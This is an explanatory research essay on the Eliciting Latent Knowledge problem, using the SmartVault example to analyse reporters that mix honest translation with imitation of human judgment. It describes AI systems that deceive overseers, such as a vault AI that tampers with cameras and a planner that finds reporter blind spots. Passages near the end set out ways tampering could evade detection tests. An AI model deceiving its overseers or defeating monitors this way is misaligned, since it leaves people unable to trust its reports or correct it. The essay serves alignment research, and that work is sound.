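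For example, suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips, and a human can see that there was a theft. The direct translator can answer "no" to "is the diamond in the room?" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip.

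A reporter can sometimes work out what a human will believe before it can work out what is true. If the predictor is very large, each further stage takes a lot of computation, so the reporter can save computation by looking for arguments that already settle the answer. The reporter described earlier, which answers "yes" once it can show either that the diamond is safe or that the human will believe it is, can often stop sooner than the direct translator. In training these beliefs are correct, so the shortcut does not increase the loss.

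The penalty fails in an example where a robber first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. The hack is perfect, and the robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the time of the hack, it isn't yet clear whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that no human will believe it did. The reporter therefore stops there and says that the diamond is safe. If the robber does steal it, the predictor computes this at a later stage that the reporter never reads.

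The following numbers are invented to show why training might reward this. Suppose the predictor takes eight stages and the diamond survives in the first three situations.

| Situation | Stage that settles the truth | Stage that settles the human's belief | Stage at which the shortcut stops | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no robber | 2 | 6 | 2 | Safe |
| Training: guards stop the robber | 4 | 6 | 4 | Safe |
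| Training: robber hacks the camera, then gives up | 8 | 3 | 3 | Safe |
| Later use: robber hacks the camera, then steals the diamond | 8 | 3 | 3 | Safe (wrong) |

Across the three training situations, the direct translator reads about 4.7 stages on average, the human simulator reads 5 and the shortcut reads 3. All of the shortcut's advantage over the translator comes from the third row. Without such situations in training, the shortcut would stop at the same stages as the translator and waste computation looking for arguments about belief. Christiano and colleagues say only that training can produce this reporter if the shortcut ever helps on the training data. They think skipping stages saves so much computation that even a small chance of it could justify a long search for an argument.

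They also describe an even faster version. Training includes only questions that humans can answer with confidence, so a label can be "no" only if a human is confident that the diamond is gone. The reporter can therefore say "safe" once it has shown that a human is very unlikely to be confident of that, without showing that the human will believe the diamond is safe. After training, it would also say "safe" in cases where an honest human would say "I can't tell".

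A different shortcut would give whichever answer the predictor settled first, whether "yes" or "no". The order in which the predictor settles the facts would then determine whether the reporter translates or imitates. This shortcut would report the theft in the example with the ripped screen, because the predictor works out the theft before it works out what people will see. It would still miss a theft by a robber who hacks the camera first.

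Christiano and colleagues note that the vault might bring about this ordering itself by tampering with the camera early, because early tampering could be the only kind that leads the reporter to say that the diamond is safe.

### Compressing what the reporter sees

Some entrants to the ELK contest proposed withholding information from the reporter instead of penalizing it for computation. A second model, the compressor, would reduce the predictor's state to a short summary with enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. They hoped that a reporter without the video would find it harder to work out what a human would believe, and would therefore translate.

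The Alignment Research Center replies that the compressor can simulate human judgment itself. It could work out how probable a human would consider each possible world, group the worlds that give the same answers to the questions, and encode the result in as short a summary as possible. The summary would contain the human's mistakes, and a reporter that read it faithfully would repeat them. The summary would also be shorter than any that allowed direct translation, because it could leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a human.

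But the simplest way to construct this summary is to list every possible world, which is not feasible. A real compressor would have to approximate it, and direct translation may or may not be the best approximation available. The Alignment Research Center says in a parenthetical remark that it expects the optimal compressor to "use something like direct-translation in some places" and something more like human imitation in others.

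This is one of ARC's clearest statements that training pressure may lead to a mixture, but the prediction comes without an argument or experiment. The speed model suggests one possible reason. If exact compression is infeasible, the compressor needs methods that take little computation, and the method that takes the least may differ from one part of the world to another.

Christiano and colleagues had already described something similar when discussing stronger versions of their penalties. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve these penalties until a typical bad reporter used knowledge of direct translation along with other tricks for answering quickly. If developers knew the other tricks in advance, they could search for a translator that scored well when combined with them, then discard the tricks. But developers generally would not know the tricks,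 because the best ones depend on the predictor, the human model and the data.

### When a mixture would not be worth it

The most direct objection to mixing is that a switch between translation and simulation adds complexity, but a switch can save more complexity than it adds if it separates concepts that are easy to translate from those that are hard to translate. In the toy model, an arbitrary exception such as the "banana" answer adds complexity without saving any, so regularization should remove it. The same goes for a reporter that translates on weekdays and simulates on weekends.

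How demanding such a switch is depends on what it has to recognize. Any reporter has to work out what a question is about, so a switch between concepts may need little more than a list of which ones to translate. At one bit per concept, the list in the example would take 3 bits. That is enough to cancel the 2 bits saved by making the door simpler to translate, but it is tiny compared with the time savings. A switch that depends on the situation may be more demanding, since the reporter has to tell which method will be faster before it has finished either. Alternating between them avoids this problem but does some work twice. The objection is therefore strong when the reporter is penalized for complexity and much weaker when it is penalized for average time.

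A second difficulty for mixtures is that the human model may cost almost nothing. The predictor already needs a good model of human behavior to forecast videos that contain people, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse it. If *H* falls to zero, pure simulation costs only 9 in the example, against 425 for translation. This doesn't change how mixtures within a single reporter compare with simulation, because both include *H*. But the separate reporters for different questions now all become simulators, because each can simulate its concept at a cost of 3, while the cheapest translation costs 5.

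The effect on time is less certain. Reusing the predictor's model of humans saves the reporter from learning one, but the reporter may still have to run it. If the predictor has already computed what people will think, the reporter can look that up, and *h* may fall below every *t*ᵢ, in which case the fastest reporter would simulate everything.

Developers might try to stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of humans. Christiano and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a reporter that learned its own model of humans could still be simpler than an honest one. In the example, blocking reuse would raise the complexity of simulation from 9 back to 109, still far below 425. They also doubt that the predictor's model of humans could be used to favor the translator.

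When a predictor is very large, translating any of its knowledge can take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. Translation is fairly easy if the predictor models the room as solid objects. It becomes harder if the predictor models molecules, then atoms, then fields, while the human model stays the same size. They grant that the example is unrealistic and that this progression could not continue forever, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect.

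To see what this does to a mixture, multiply all three translation times in the example by the same factor and keep *h* at 100. Before the cost of the switch, the fastest reporter changes like this:

| Factor | Translation times | Fastest reporter translates | Its average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 4, 80 | Everything | about 28 |
| 1 | 5, 20, 400 | The door and the diamond | about 42 |
| 10 | 50, 200, 4,000 | The door | about 83 |
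| 25 | 125, 500, 10,000 | Nothing | 100 |

The mixture is fastest for factors between 0.25 and 20, an 80-fold range that equals the ratio between the longest translation time, 400, and the shortest, 5. If translation times vary widely, a mixture may remain the fastest reporter while the predictor grows a great deal. If they are all about the same, the fastest reporter would change from a translator to a simulator with hardly any mixture in between. Nobody knows how widely translation times vary in real systems, and there is no reason why they should all rise in proportion as the predictor grows.

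The calculation also assumes that simulation stays equally fast as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues see some hope for the direct translator here, because a simulator that tries its best on hard questions has to do its own reasoning from the evidence, while the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning. This advantage may increase with the size of the predictor. If *h* rose to 500 in the original example, translation would be faster for all three concepts and the direct translator would be the fastest reporter, with an average of about 142. Checks that catch inconsistent answers might raise *h* further.

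For this to work, the training questions would have to be hard for a simulator but not for the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give an encrypted message as an example that would not help. Nobody without the key can work out the original text in a reasonable time, so neither the simulator nor the translator could answer the question. They leave the search for a suitable dataset to further research. *Musings on the Speed Prior* calls the argument fragile because it relies on correct reasoning with the human model being too hard on the same questions that humans were able to label.

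## How training history and gaps in the labels can leave a mixture

Training may not end at the reporter that does best overall on the training objective. Developers build predictors up in stages, so a reporter may inherit parts that suited an earlier predictor. People also label some topics wrongly and leave others unlabeled. Either the training history or the flaws in the labels can produce a mixture, even when a reporter that only translates or only imitates would do better on the objective.

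### Training a reporter alongside a growing predictor

Christiano and colleagues note that developers may have to train the predictor in rounds, each on more sophisticated plans than the last, but they leave these rounds out of their analysis because they don't expect them to change the problem. Several entrants in the ELK contest, among them Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, proposed using the rounds to keep the reporter honest. The Alignment Research Center gave the idea a prize because none of the counterexamples published up to then defeated it.

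The proposal replaces the single powerful predictor with a sequence *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ, each a little stronger than the one before. Developers train a reporter *R*ₖ for each predictor. They penalize the complexity of the change from *R*ₖ to *R*ₖ₊₁ rather than the complexity of the final reporter. If *M*₁ is simple enough, translation may be the easiest way to answer, and *R*₁ will be a direct translator. If each predictor is close enough to the next, adjusting the translator should always take a smaller change than building a human simulator, which adds at least a fixed amount of complexity.

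As an invented example, suppose the first translator has a complexity of 50, a human simulator has a complexity of 100, and each new predictor requires changes to the translator with a complexity of 5. After twenty steps, the translator's complexity is 150, so training a new reporter for the final predictor would favor the simulator. But at each step, updating the translator takes a change of 5, while switching to the simulator takes a change of about 100, so the translator survives all twenty steps.

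ARC links the proposal to an optimistic view common among machine learning researchers. On this view, a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because it needs only small updates to remain honest and would need a larger one to become dishonest.

ARC replies that a predictor may acquire a second, fundamentally different way of predicting the world, which it calls a mode. Forecasting the Game of Life cell by cell is one mode and forecasting it in terms of gliders is another, and there may be nothing in between. The predictor can still change smoothly. For example, it might average the forecasts from the two modes, giving the new one a weight of 1% at first and more later. But the translator can't change gradually, because it needs a whole new set of translations for the new mode, however little that mode contributes to the forecast.

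While the new mode has little weight, the reporter can ignore it and keep translating the old one. Once the predictor needs the new mode to handle some situations correctly, the reporter starts getting labeled questions wrong, and training has to add something to it. Suppose the old translator still has a complexity of 50 at that point. Adding a translator for the new mode would increase complexity by 300, while adding a human simulator and a switch would increase it by 105 (100 for the simulator and 5 for the switch).

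| Change to the reporter | Complexity added | Complexity removed | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a translator for the new mode | 300 | 0 | 350 |
| Keep the old translator and simulate for the new mode | 105 | 0 | 155 |
| Simulate everything and delete the old translator | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Full translation loses by any measure, since it adds the most and ends up the largest. Whether the old translator survives depends on what the penalty counts:

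- If it counts total complexity, the pure simulator wins by 100 to 155.
- If it counts only additions, the pure simulator wins by 100 to 105, because a reporter that simulates everything needs no switch.
- If it counts additions and removals equally, the mixture wins by 105 to 150.

The old translator therefore survives only if dropping it brings no net gain. In this example, dropping it brings a gain only if removing a unit of complexity counts for more than a tenth as much as adding one. Weight decay, which pulls all of a network's weights towards zero, works against the old translator because it favors removing anything the reporter can do without. Without such pressure, a translator that answers its questions correctly creates no error for gradient descent to reduce, so it may stay.

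The Alignment Research Center concluded that the likely result was "mixes between the direct translator and human simulator". It showed that a simulator can be a smaller addition than a second translator, but it didn't compare the mixture with a reporter that simulates everything. The conclusion is plausible for the proposal, which penalizes change, but less plausible for ordinary training, which often penalizes size.

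Even under the proposal, the old translator may not last. The complexity of building a simulator protected it, but the reporter now contains one. Suppose the next predictor represents the diamond slightly differently, and repairing the translator takes a change of 5. Extending the switch so that the simulator also answers questions about the diamond might take a change of only 1. Concepts could then move to the simulator one by one, each when its translation next needed repair, making the mixture a stage on the way to a pure simulator. ARC doesn't discuss this possibility, but it follows from the same way of counting.

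One reason for hope is that the predictor might learn to convert one mode into the other. In the Game of Life, it might forecast quiet regions using gliders and convert the gliders into cells to simulate a region in more detail. A reporter could reuse this conversion and then apply its old translator. If reusing it had a complexity of 20, extending the reporter to full translation would be a much smaller change than adding a simulator.

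ARC answers that its hard cases already assume that translating into human concepts is more complex than either mode. It also finds it easy to assume that the predictor would improve its forecasts more by refining the new mode than by learning to convert between the two modes, until the new mode replaced the old. This worst-case assumption shows that the proposal can fail, but not how often it would. A predictor that had to combine both modes within one scene would have more use for a conversion than one that used them in separate situations.

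### Mistakes confined to one topic

A mixture can also arise with a single, fixed predictor if the labels contain mistakes. Mistaken labels favor a reporter that copies human judgment, but if they all concern one topic, the reporter needs to copy it only on that topic.

Suppose people label 1,000 questions. They answer the 900 questions about the door and the diamond correctly. Of the 100 questions about tampering, 10 involve a thief who plays a recording to the camera, and the labelers always mistake the recording for live video.

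| Reporter | Mismatches on door and diamond | Mismatches on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 10 |
| Translates door and diamond, simulates tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 |

The simulator and the mixture both fit the labels better than the direct translator does, but the simulator fits them no better than the mixture. Which of those two training produces depends on other penalties, and a penalty on average computation time can favor the mixture.

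Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that favored the translator given perfect labels would also tolerate a small number of errors. This margin can differ from one concept to another. Suppose that each mismatch adds 1 to the loss and each unit of time adds λ. Let *e*ᵢ be the share of questions about concept *i* that people mislabel in a predictable way. Ignoring the switch, translating concept *i* remains the better choice if

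*e*ᵢ < λ × (*h* − *t*ᵢ),

where *h* is the time that simulation takes and *t*ᵢ is the time that translation takes. With the times used earlier (*h* = 100, and translation times of 5, 20 and 400) and λ = 0.001, translation survives an error rate of up to 9.5% for the door and 8% for the diamond. For tampering it loses even with perfect labels. Errors are also likely to be most common for tampering, since it is the hardest of the three for people to see.

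Imitating labelers' errors improves a reporter's training score only if the errors are predictable. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes from learnable ones, which occur when the evaluator's most probable answer, given what the AI observes, differs from the most probable truth. If labelers miss 30% of the replayed recordings and nothing indicates which ones, a reporter that must answer yes or no still matches the most labels by reporting the tampering. If they miss 80%, it matches the most by denying it. A reporter that gives probabilities is more sensitive to labelers' errors, because even at a 30% miss rate it can lower its loss by reporting a 70% chance of tampering when the predictor is certain that tampering occurred.

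A reporter could also fit the labelers' errors by memorizing exceptions instead of simulating human judgment. For example, it might translate what the AI knows about tampering except when a thief plays a recording, and then deny the tampering. It would still be honest about all other kinds of tampering, whereas a reporter that simulates people would be wrong about every trick they can't see. The exception may be simpler to learn if labelers make one kind of mistake, but a single model of how people judge cameras may account for fifty kinds. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* similarly argues that models may correct some errors in their feedback, but are likely to learn a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, if it removes a lot of loss.

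### Remedies for bad labels

Christiano and colleagues suggest four ways to reduce the damage. One is to stop rewarding exact imitation. The reporter gives an answer, a second process generates an alternative, and the reporter incurs a loss only if a human finds its answer unambiguously worse. The simulator then no longer gains an advantage from matching harmless variations in what people would have said. Probabilities are a problem, because an answer of 10% is not unambiguously worse than 90% when the diamond turns out to be safe. To avoid this, the reporter can answer questions about one definite scenario drawn from the predictor's forecast. But the method doesn't help when labelers are confidently wrong. If they are sure that a recording is live video, they will judge the honest answer to be worse.

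Christiano and colleagues also propose training an AI critic to point out how a human's answer might be wrong. The human can then leave doubtful cases unlabeled, as long as enough confident labels remain. They think the critic's task is fairly easy for an AI that can predict both events and human judgments. They concede that a sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, but hope that methods such as debate between AIs would prevent this.

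A third remedy is to make the reporter learn from fewer examples. If it needs only 10,000, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. However, some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter share the predictor's parameters, may favor the simulator, and the honest reporter may need a lot of data in the cases where translation is complex. Mistakes can also be concentrated in one topic even when the average error rate is low. An error rate of one in 10,000 across a million labels produces 100 mistakes, and if they all fall among 1,000 questions about tampering, 10% of the labels on that topic are wrong.

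Finally, developers could look for the labels that matter most. Christiano and colleagues consider a target of one error in a billion and think that taking such care over every label might be too expensive. They suggest starting from questions on which the translator and the simulator disagree, then using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's answers, to find the labels that push the reporter towards simulation. Developers would discard or recheck those labels. This suits a few isolated mistakes, but when people make the same mistake hundreds of times, removing any one example changes little because the others have the same effect.

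Some entrants in the ELK contest proposed collecting flawed labels from increasingly careful overseers, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on up to *H*(*N*), in the hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries that the reporter would instead learn to simulate some better overseer, *H*(*M*), who still misses some tampering. Attaching the number *n* to each label would force the reporter to learn how the answers change with care, including the early mistakes. ARC expects that the simplest way to do this is to model the process that produced the labels. If asked about an overseer far beyond any that this process could produce, such a model might behave badly, for instance by treating the number as an accident.

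*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a version of this idea that describes the evaluator in words. Its small experiments improved the models' answers, though results in one varied widely between training runs. Tags can teach a reporter only about topics where more careful overseers gave different answers. If every overseer mistakes a recording for live video, the tags contain no information about that mistake. The reporter might then learn to answer truthfully about the door, where extra care corrected the labels, but still imitate human judgment about recordings.

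### Questions that nobody labels

If labelers skip doubtful cases, the reporter has no wrong labels to copy in those cases, but it also has nothing to learn from. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem for perfect labels applies to this situation.

The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The causal influence diagram for this example has a decision node for the AI's answer, a utility node for its reward, and chance nodes for everything else, including the three measurements and whether the sun was shining. An arrow from a variable to the decision node means that the AI sees that variable before it answers. Arrows run from sunshine to the measurements because sunshine influences them. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of the sunshine and can't base the reward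 on it.

A variable is observable for an agent making a decision if an arrow runs from the variable to that decision, and latent otherwise. The training objective can depend only on variables that are observable for the developers. In ELK, Friedl and colleagues use "latent" to mean latent for the person asking the question, whether or not the AI can see the variable.

An AI may know about such a variable because it observes more than a human does. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An AI may also understand the same observations better. A drone's operator can receive the same laser measurements as the drone's AI and still be unable to work out the shapes of the objects around the drone. The SmartVault is like the drone case, since the human and the predictor both have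 the video and the actions.

An agent assigns a policy to every distribution of situations. It is robustly capable if each policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under that distribution. It is robustly capable on a set *S* of distributions if this holds for every distribution in *S*. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the prior probability of wind or the other measurements.

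The theorem concerns training on a set *S* that leaves out some possible distributions. It makes three assumptions:

- The reward is 1 if the AI's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on *S* but makes some on a distribution outside *S*.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on *S*. This means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

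It follows that the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define two reward functions. *U* rewards the answer that is most probably true given what the AI observes. *Ũ* rewards the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. On *S* the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal for *U* and *Ũ*.
3. On some distribution outside *S* the evaluator is wrong, so the two functions reward different answers there.
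4. Take an agent that has an accurate model of the world and is optimal for *Ũ* everywhere. By step 2, it is also optimal for *U* on *S*, so it is robustly capable there.
5. An indifferent strategy may produce this agent, which repeats the evaluator's mistake outside *S*.

The proof treats step 3 as a substantial divergence, which the paper defines as a case where optimizing one function gives very bad results by the measure of the other. But if people rarely ask the question that the evaluator gets wrong, the expected loss could be small. The conclusion about honesty still holds, because one dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest by the paper's definition.

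The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A penalty on complexity or time may favor one of the two agents, and the sequence of reporters is meant to favor the honest one through the history of training. Indifference is defined by what the developers know, so a strategy with a strong bias they don't know about still counts as indifferent, and the theorem describes only what developers can rule out.

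Besides the shared set of variables, the paper makes other assumptions that leave its setting simpler than real training. It assumes that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes and that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues themselves call the second assumption overly optimistic.

The theorem about learnable mistakes has further conditions because it relies on earlier results by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Those results imply that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment, and the proof uses this to show that the AI doesn't believe the evaluator's mistaken answer. The results hold for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node, provided that different distributions can call for different policies and that the decision doesn't affect anything else that influences the reward.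 A vault that acted on the reporter's answers and earned its reward from what happened next would violate the last condition.

### Whether the theorems cover partial honesty

Both theorems contrast an honest agent with one that simulates the evaluator. The paper mostly discusses questions about a single latent variable, *Y*. Its appendix defines what it means for a policy to be honest about one variable, but neither theorem states that training may produce an agent that is honest about the diamond but not about tampering.

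The proof for perfect labels can be extended to cover a mixture. Friedl and colleagues don't take this step, so the extension is an inference from their argument. Suppose there are several latent variables, and let *K* be any set of them. Define a reward *U*ₖ that rewards the answer most likely to be true for variables in *K* and the evaluator's answer for the rest. The evaluator is right about all the variables on *S*, so every choice of *K* leads to the same optimal policies there. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce an agent that is optimal everywhere for any one of these rewards.

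With three variables (the door, the diamond and tampering), there are eight choices of *K*. One gives the honest agent, one gives the evaluation simulator, and six give mixtures. The theorem provides no probabilities, so this count doesn't imply a six-in-eight chance of a mixture. The eight agents all behave differently only if the evaluator makes mistakes about each variable somewhere outside *S*. The same construction works for situations, giving an agent that is honest on some distributions outside *S* and simulates the evaluator on others.

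The theorem about learnable mistakes can also allow mixtures. It concludes that every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator, but the proof establishes only that the agent repeats the evaluator's answer to a question that the evaluator gets wrong in training. If the evaluator's mistakes in training all concern tampering, the labels rule out the four agents that are honest about tampering. That leaves the full simulator and three mixtures that are honest about the door, the diamond or both. The paper doesn't draw this inference either. The result matches the earlier example of the replayed recordings, in which the labels ruled out the direct translator but didn't decide between a mixture and the simulator.

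Developers might try to fill the gap with simulated worlds, where they know the truth even about tampering that no human could detect. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build simulations varied and realistic enough for this, and it expects predictors trained only on them to be weaker than predictors trained on the real world. If developers train on both, a reporter that translates in the simulations may not translate in the real world. It could match every label by translating for simulated vaults and imitating human judgment about real ones, as long as something in the predictor's state indicated which kind of vault it was.

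## How mixed reporters fail

A mixed reporter can imitate human judgment on many questions without hiding anything. People may be right about the facts, or the predictor may be wrong too, perhaps because a human operator thought of a trick that fools it. The question may also use a human concept too vague for any answer to be clearly false, such as the miasma that people blamed for flu.

Christiano and colleagues say a reporter fails only if it gives a clearly wrong answer when the AI knew better, so borderline cases don't count. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the real one has plainly robbed the vault. But if someone replaced the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one over many years, it would be unclear whether this was a robbery, and a reporter could give the human's answer without failing.

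Simulation can be harmless for one question and harmful for another about the same object. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. Whether the object is really a strawberry has no clear answer, so a simulated "yes" hides nothing. But the object clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant, so a simulated "yes" to that question would be false. Similarly, in the case of the poisoned party guests, a simulated answer about miasma does little harm if the reporter translates the answer to "Did someone poison the guests?" If it simulates that answer too, the hosts will air the rooms instead of looking for the poisoner.

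The harm is greatest for questions about what produced a reassuring scene. If a camera shows healthy people, a person who has only the video will infer that they are living normally in front of the camera, even if the camera is filming actors, automata or a moving picture.

### Why the harm lies where humans cannot check

When a mixed reporter imitates human judgment, its answer is wrong only if the human's answer would be wrong. The imitation is therefore harmful only on questions where people are mistaken and the predictor is not.

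The concepts that are hardest to translate may also be the ones people judge worst, as with tampering, but people judge some hard-to-translate concepts well. Whether a face looks sad might be very hard to translate from a predictor that tracks molecules, yet people can tell easily, so simulating their answer would do little harm.

Developers can let labelers check more, for instance by showing them readings from extra sensors that the predictor never has to forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that the reporter could learn to predict these readings too, then answer as a human would after seeing them all. Its remaining errors would concern events that none of the sensors reveal. In an extreme example, the AI covertly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with imitations. If someone breaks an egg, the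 machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. Even a reporter that simulated a well-equipped investigator would say that the egg was real.

### What a perfect test score shows

Suppose that developers ask a reporter 1,000 questions whose answers they can check, and it gets them all right. Let *F* be the hypothesis that it is a full translator and *M* the hypothesis that it is a mixed reporter. Bayes' rule gives

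odds of *F* against *M* after the test = odds before × P(1,000 correct | *F*) / P(1,000 correct | *M*).

If both reporters would answer every question correctly, both probabilities are 1, and the odds don't change no matter how many more questions of the same sort we ask.

The result depends on the mixture making no mistakes on the test. A mixture that gets 1% of questions wrong would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, chance of a perfect score on 1,000 questions, so a perfect score would multiply the odds in favor of a full translator over that mixture by about 23,000. A long test can therefore expose a reporter that errs on checkable questions, but a mixture can imitate human judgment on those questions and still answer them correctly.

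Developers can rule out a pure human simulator by asking questions that anyone watching the video might get wrong but whose answers people can check later by opening the vault. A human simulator would fail these questions, but a full translator would pass, and so would a mixture that translates the relevant concepts. Suppose developers initially give the full translator a probability of 20%, the mixture 30% and the simulator 50%. Many correct answers would rule out the simulator, leaving the full translator at 40% and the mixture at 60%. The developers would be right to trust the reporter more than before, but more questions of this sort would not raise the probability of a full translator above 40%.

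Testing whether answers are useful may be worse than testing whether they are correct. The Alignment Research Center considers rewarding a reporter when its answers help a human predict later video. If the camera is hacked, "the diamond is safe" helps the human predict that the screen will keep showing a diamond. The simulator answers as if the world works the way the human expects, so this test can favor simulation over translation.

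A similar problem affects tests of tools that describe a language model's internal state in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied tools in which a second model, the verbalizer, receives the first model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and answers questions about them. The benchmark questions covered simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 as both models, the better of two existing methods answered 64% of the questions correctly. The same model also scored 64% when it received only the original text. With another model, Ministral, the score was 68% with the text alone and 61% with activations.

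The benchmark therefore could not show whether the verbalizer had read anything from the activations beyond the text. Li and colleagues then tested cases in which the two models knew different things, and found that a verbalizer often filled gaps with its own knowledge. This differs from human simulation, which draws on a model of what people believe, but it shows how a system can appear to report what another model knows while supplying some of the answers itself.

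### What a search finds

The SmartVault's planner makes a reporter's rare errors matter much more. If some bad plans get good reports, a planner that searches for good reports can find those plans, even if it doesn't understand the reporter or intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 is bad but the reporter labels it safe. The chance that 1,000 independent plans include at least one such plan is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% for 100 plans and 99% for 5,000.

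The planner chooses a bad plan that passes the reporter only if that plan scores at least as well as every genuinely safe plan the search has found. If such bad plans always score higher than safe ones, the planner chooses one whenever it finds one, and the risk of a bad choice is 63% after searching 1,000 plans and 99% after 5,000. If safe plans always score higher, the planner chooses a bad plan only when it has found no safe one, so a longer search eventually makes the vault safer.

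If all the approved plans have the same score and the planner picks one at random, the risk doesn't depend on the length of the search, provided that it finds at least one approved plan. The risk is then the share of approved plans that are bad. With one plan in 1,000 bad but approved, it depends on how common safe plans are:

| Share of all plans that are safe and approved | Chance that the chosen plan is bad |
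|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The reporter makes the same number of errors in every row, but the diamond is harder to protect in some rows than in others. Many plans work against a weak thief, so the reporter's errors hardly matter. If the thief is strong, the reporter may have misjudged nearly every plan that seems to work.

Plans that involve tampering will probably often score higher than safe ones. If a plan protects the real diamond, the camera records whatever happens, including a struggle or a broken lamp, whereas a plan that controls the camera can show whichever video the raters like best. Christiano and colleagues note that a video that replaces the real scene could show almost anything, so it will look normal only if someone has worked to make it look normal. In the SmartVault, the search for plans can do this by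 discarding every plan whose fake video looks odd. Tampering loses this advantage if the score depends only on a yes-or-no report of safety.

The assumption that plans are independent is also unrealistic. If 5,000 plans are variations on a few ideas, they may all fail to fool the reporter, so the 99% figure is too high. But a planner that keeps improving its most promising plans may find a blind spot sooner than one that samples plans at random.

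Rejecting the bad plans a reporter recognizes may not help with the ones it misses. The Alignment Research Center considers detecting covert tampering by its similarity to tampering that people can see. Its counterexample is an AI that first installs a device to cut the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any small change to the plan then prevents the tampering, so there is no similar plan with visible tampering. If developers reject all the tampering they can recognize, the tampering that remains may be of this kind.

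Its other example is a test that treats a vault as suspicious if a short experiment can reveal that something is wrong. Suppose that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps produces a deception that takes *N* steps to undo. Tampering for 200 steps can then be exposed in 10 steps. Tampering for 1,100 steps takes 100 steps to expose, about as long as it would take to tamper with an untouched vault and make it look suspicious. With more tampering than that, the compromised vault looks safer than an untouched one, and a planner that prefers vaults that look safe will favor it.

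### Trust carried over to simulated answers

A mixed reporter can earn trust on the questions it translates, then mislead people on the questions where it imitates human judgment, and they can lose their diamond as a result. Suppose the reporter correctly says where a thief is hiding and which door is unlocked, although the video shows neither. When it then says that nobody has touched the camera, the owner has good reason to think this answer also draws on more than the video, even though it is only what the owner would have concluded anyway.

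In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people extend trust in this way. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The dataset has 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change, so people don't conclude that a model is reliable about everything. They extend trust between questions that seem related, and a simple language model could predict fairly well which pairs these would be.

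This is a problem for overseers because a mixed reporter may translate on one question and imitate human judgment on another that people see as related. Questions about a door and a camera in the same vault seem closely related, but one may be far easier to translate than the other. The survey used ordinary test questions and single answers, so it doesn't show how much a vault's owner would trust a reporter after months of use.

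Vafa and colleagues also show that a model that can answer more questions correctly can be less accurate in use. One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question that the other does. They prove that if neither model is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions will make the dominated model more accurate in use. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and people use it only for arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People assume that it can do all three, and if they divide their questions equally among the three subjects, it gets a third of them wrong.

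A partial translator can dominate a human simulator in the same sense. If the predictor is right and the reporter doesn't feed its translated facts into its simulations, the reporter is right whenever the simulator is, and also on translated questions that people would get wrong. The proof shows that some pattern of use would reverse the ranking, but not that people would adopt it. The survey data suggest that they sometimes would. When the stakes were high, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction made people overconfident.

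### True facts that lead to a false conclusion

An informed simulator can mislead people even if every premise it gives them is true, because its conclusion can still be wrong when people don't understand what the translated facts imply. In the earlier example, this is why a reporter that knew the door was open still put the chance of theft at only 1%.

Christiano and colleagues describe a case, for another purpose, in which a translated fact makes no difference. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. In some situations, people think there is a 1% chance that the vault will succeed and a 1% chance that it will instead tamper with the camera to show a safe diamond. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and is a first step towards hacking the camera. The predictor knows this and gives such plans a 49% chance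 of tampering. People can notice the memory accesses but don't know what they mean, so their estimate stays at 1%.

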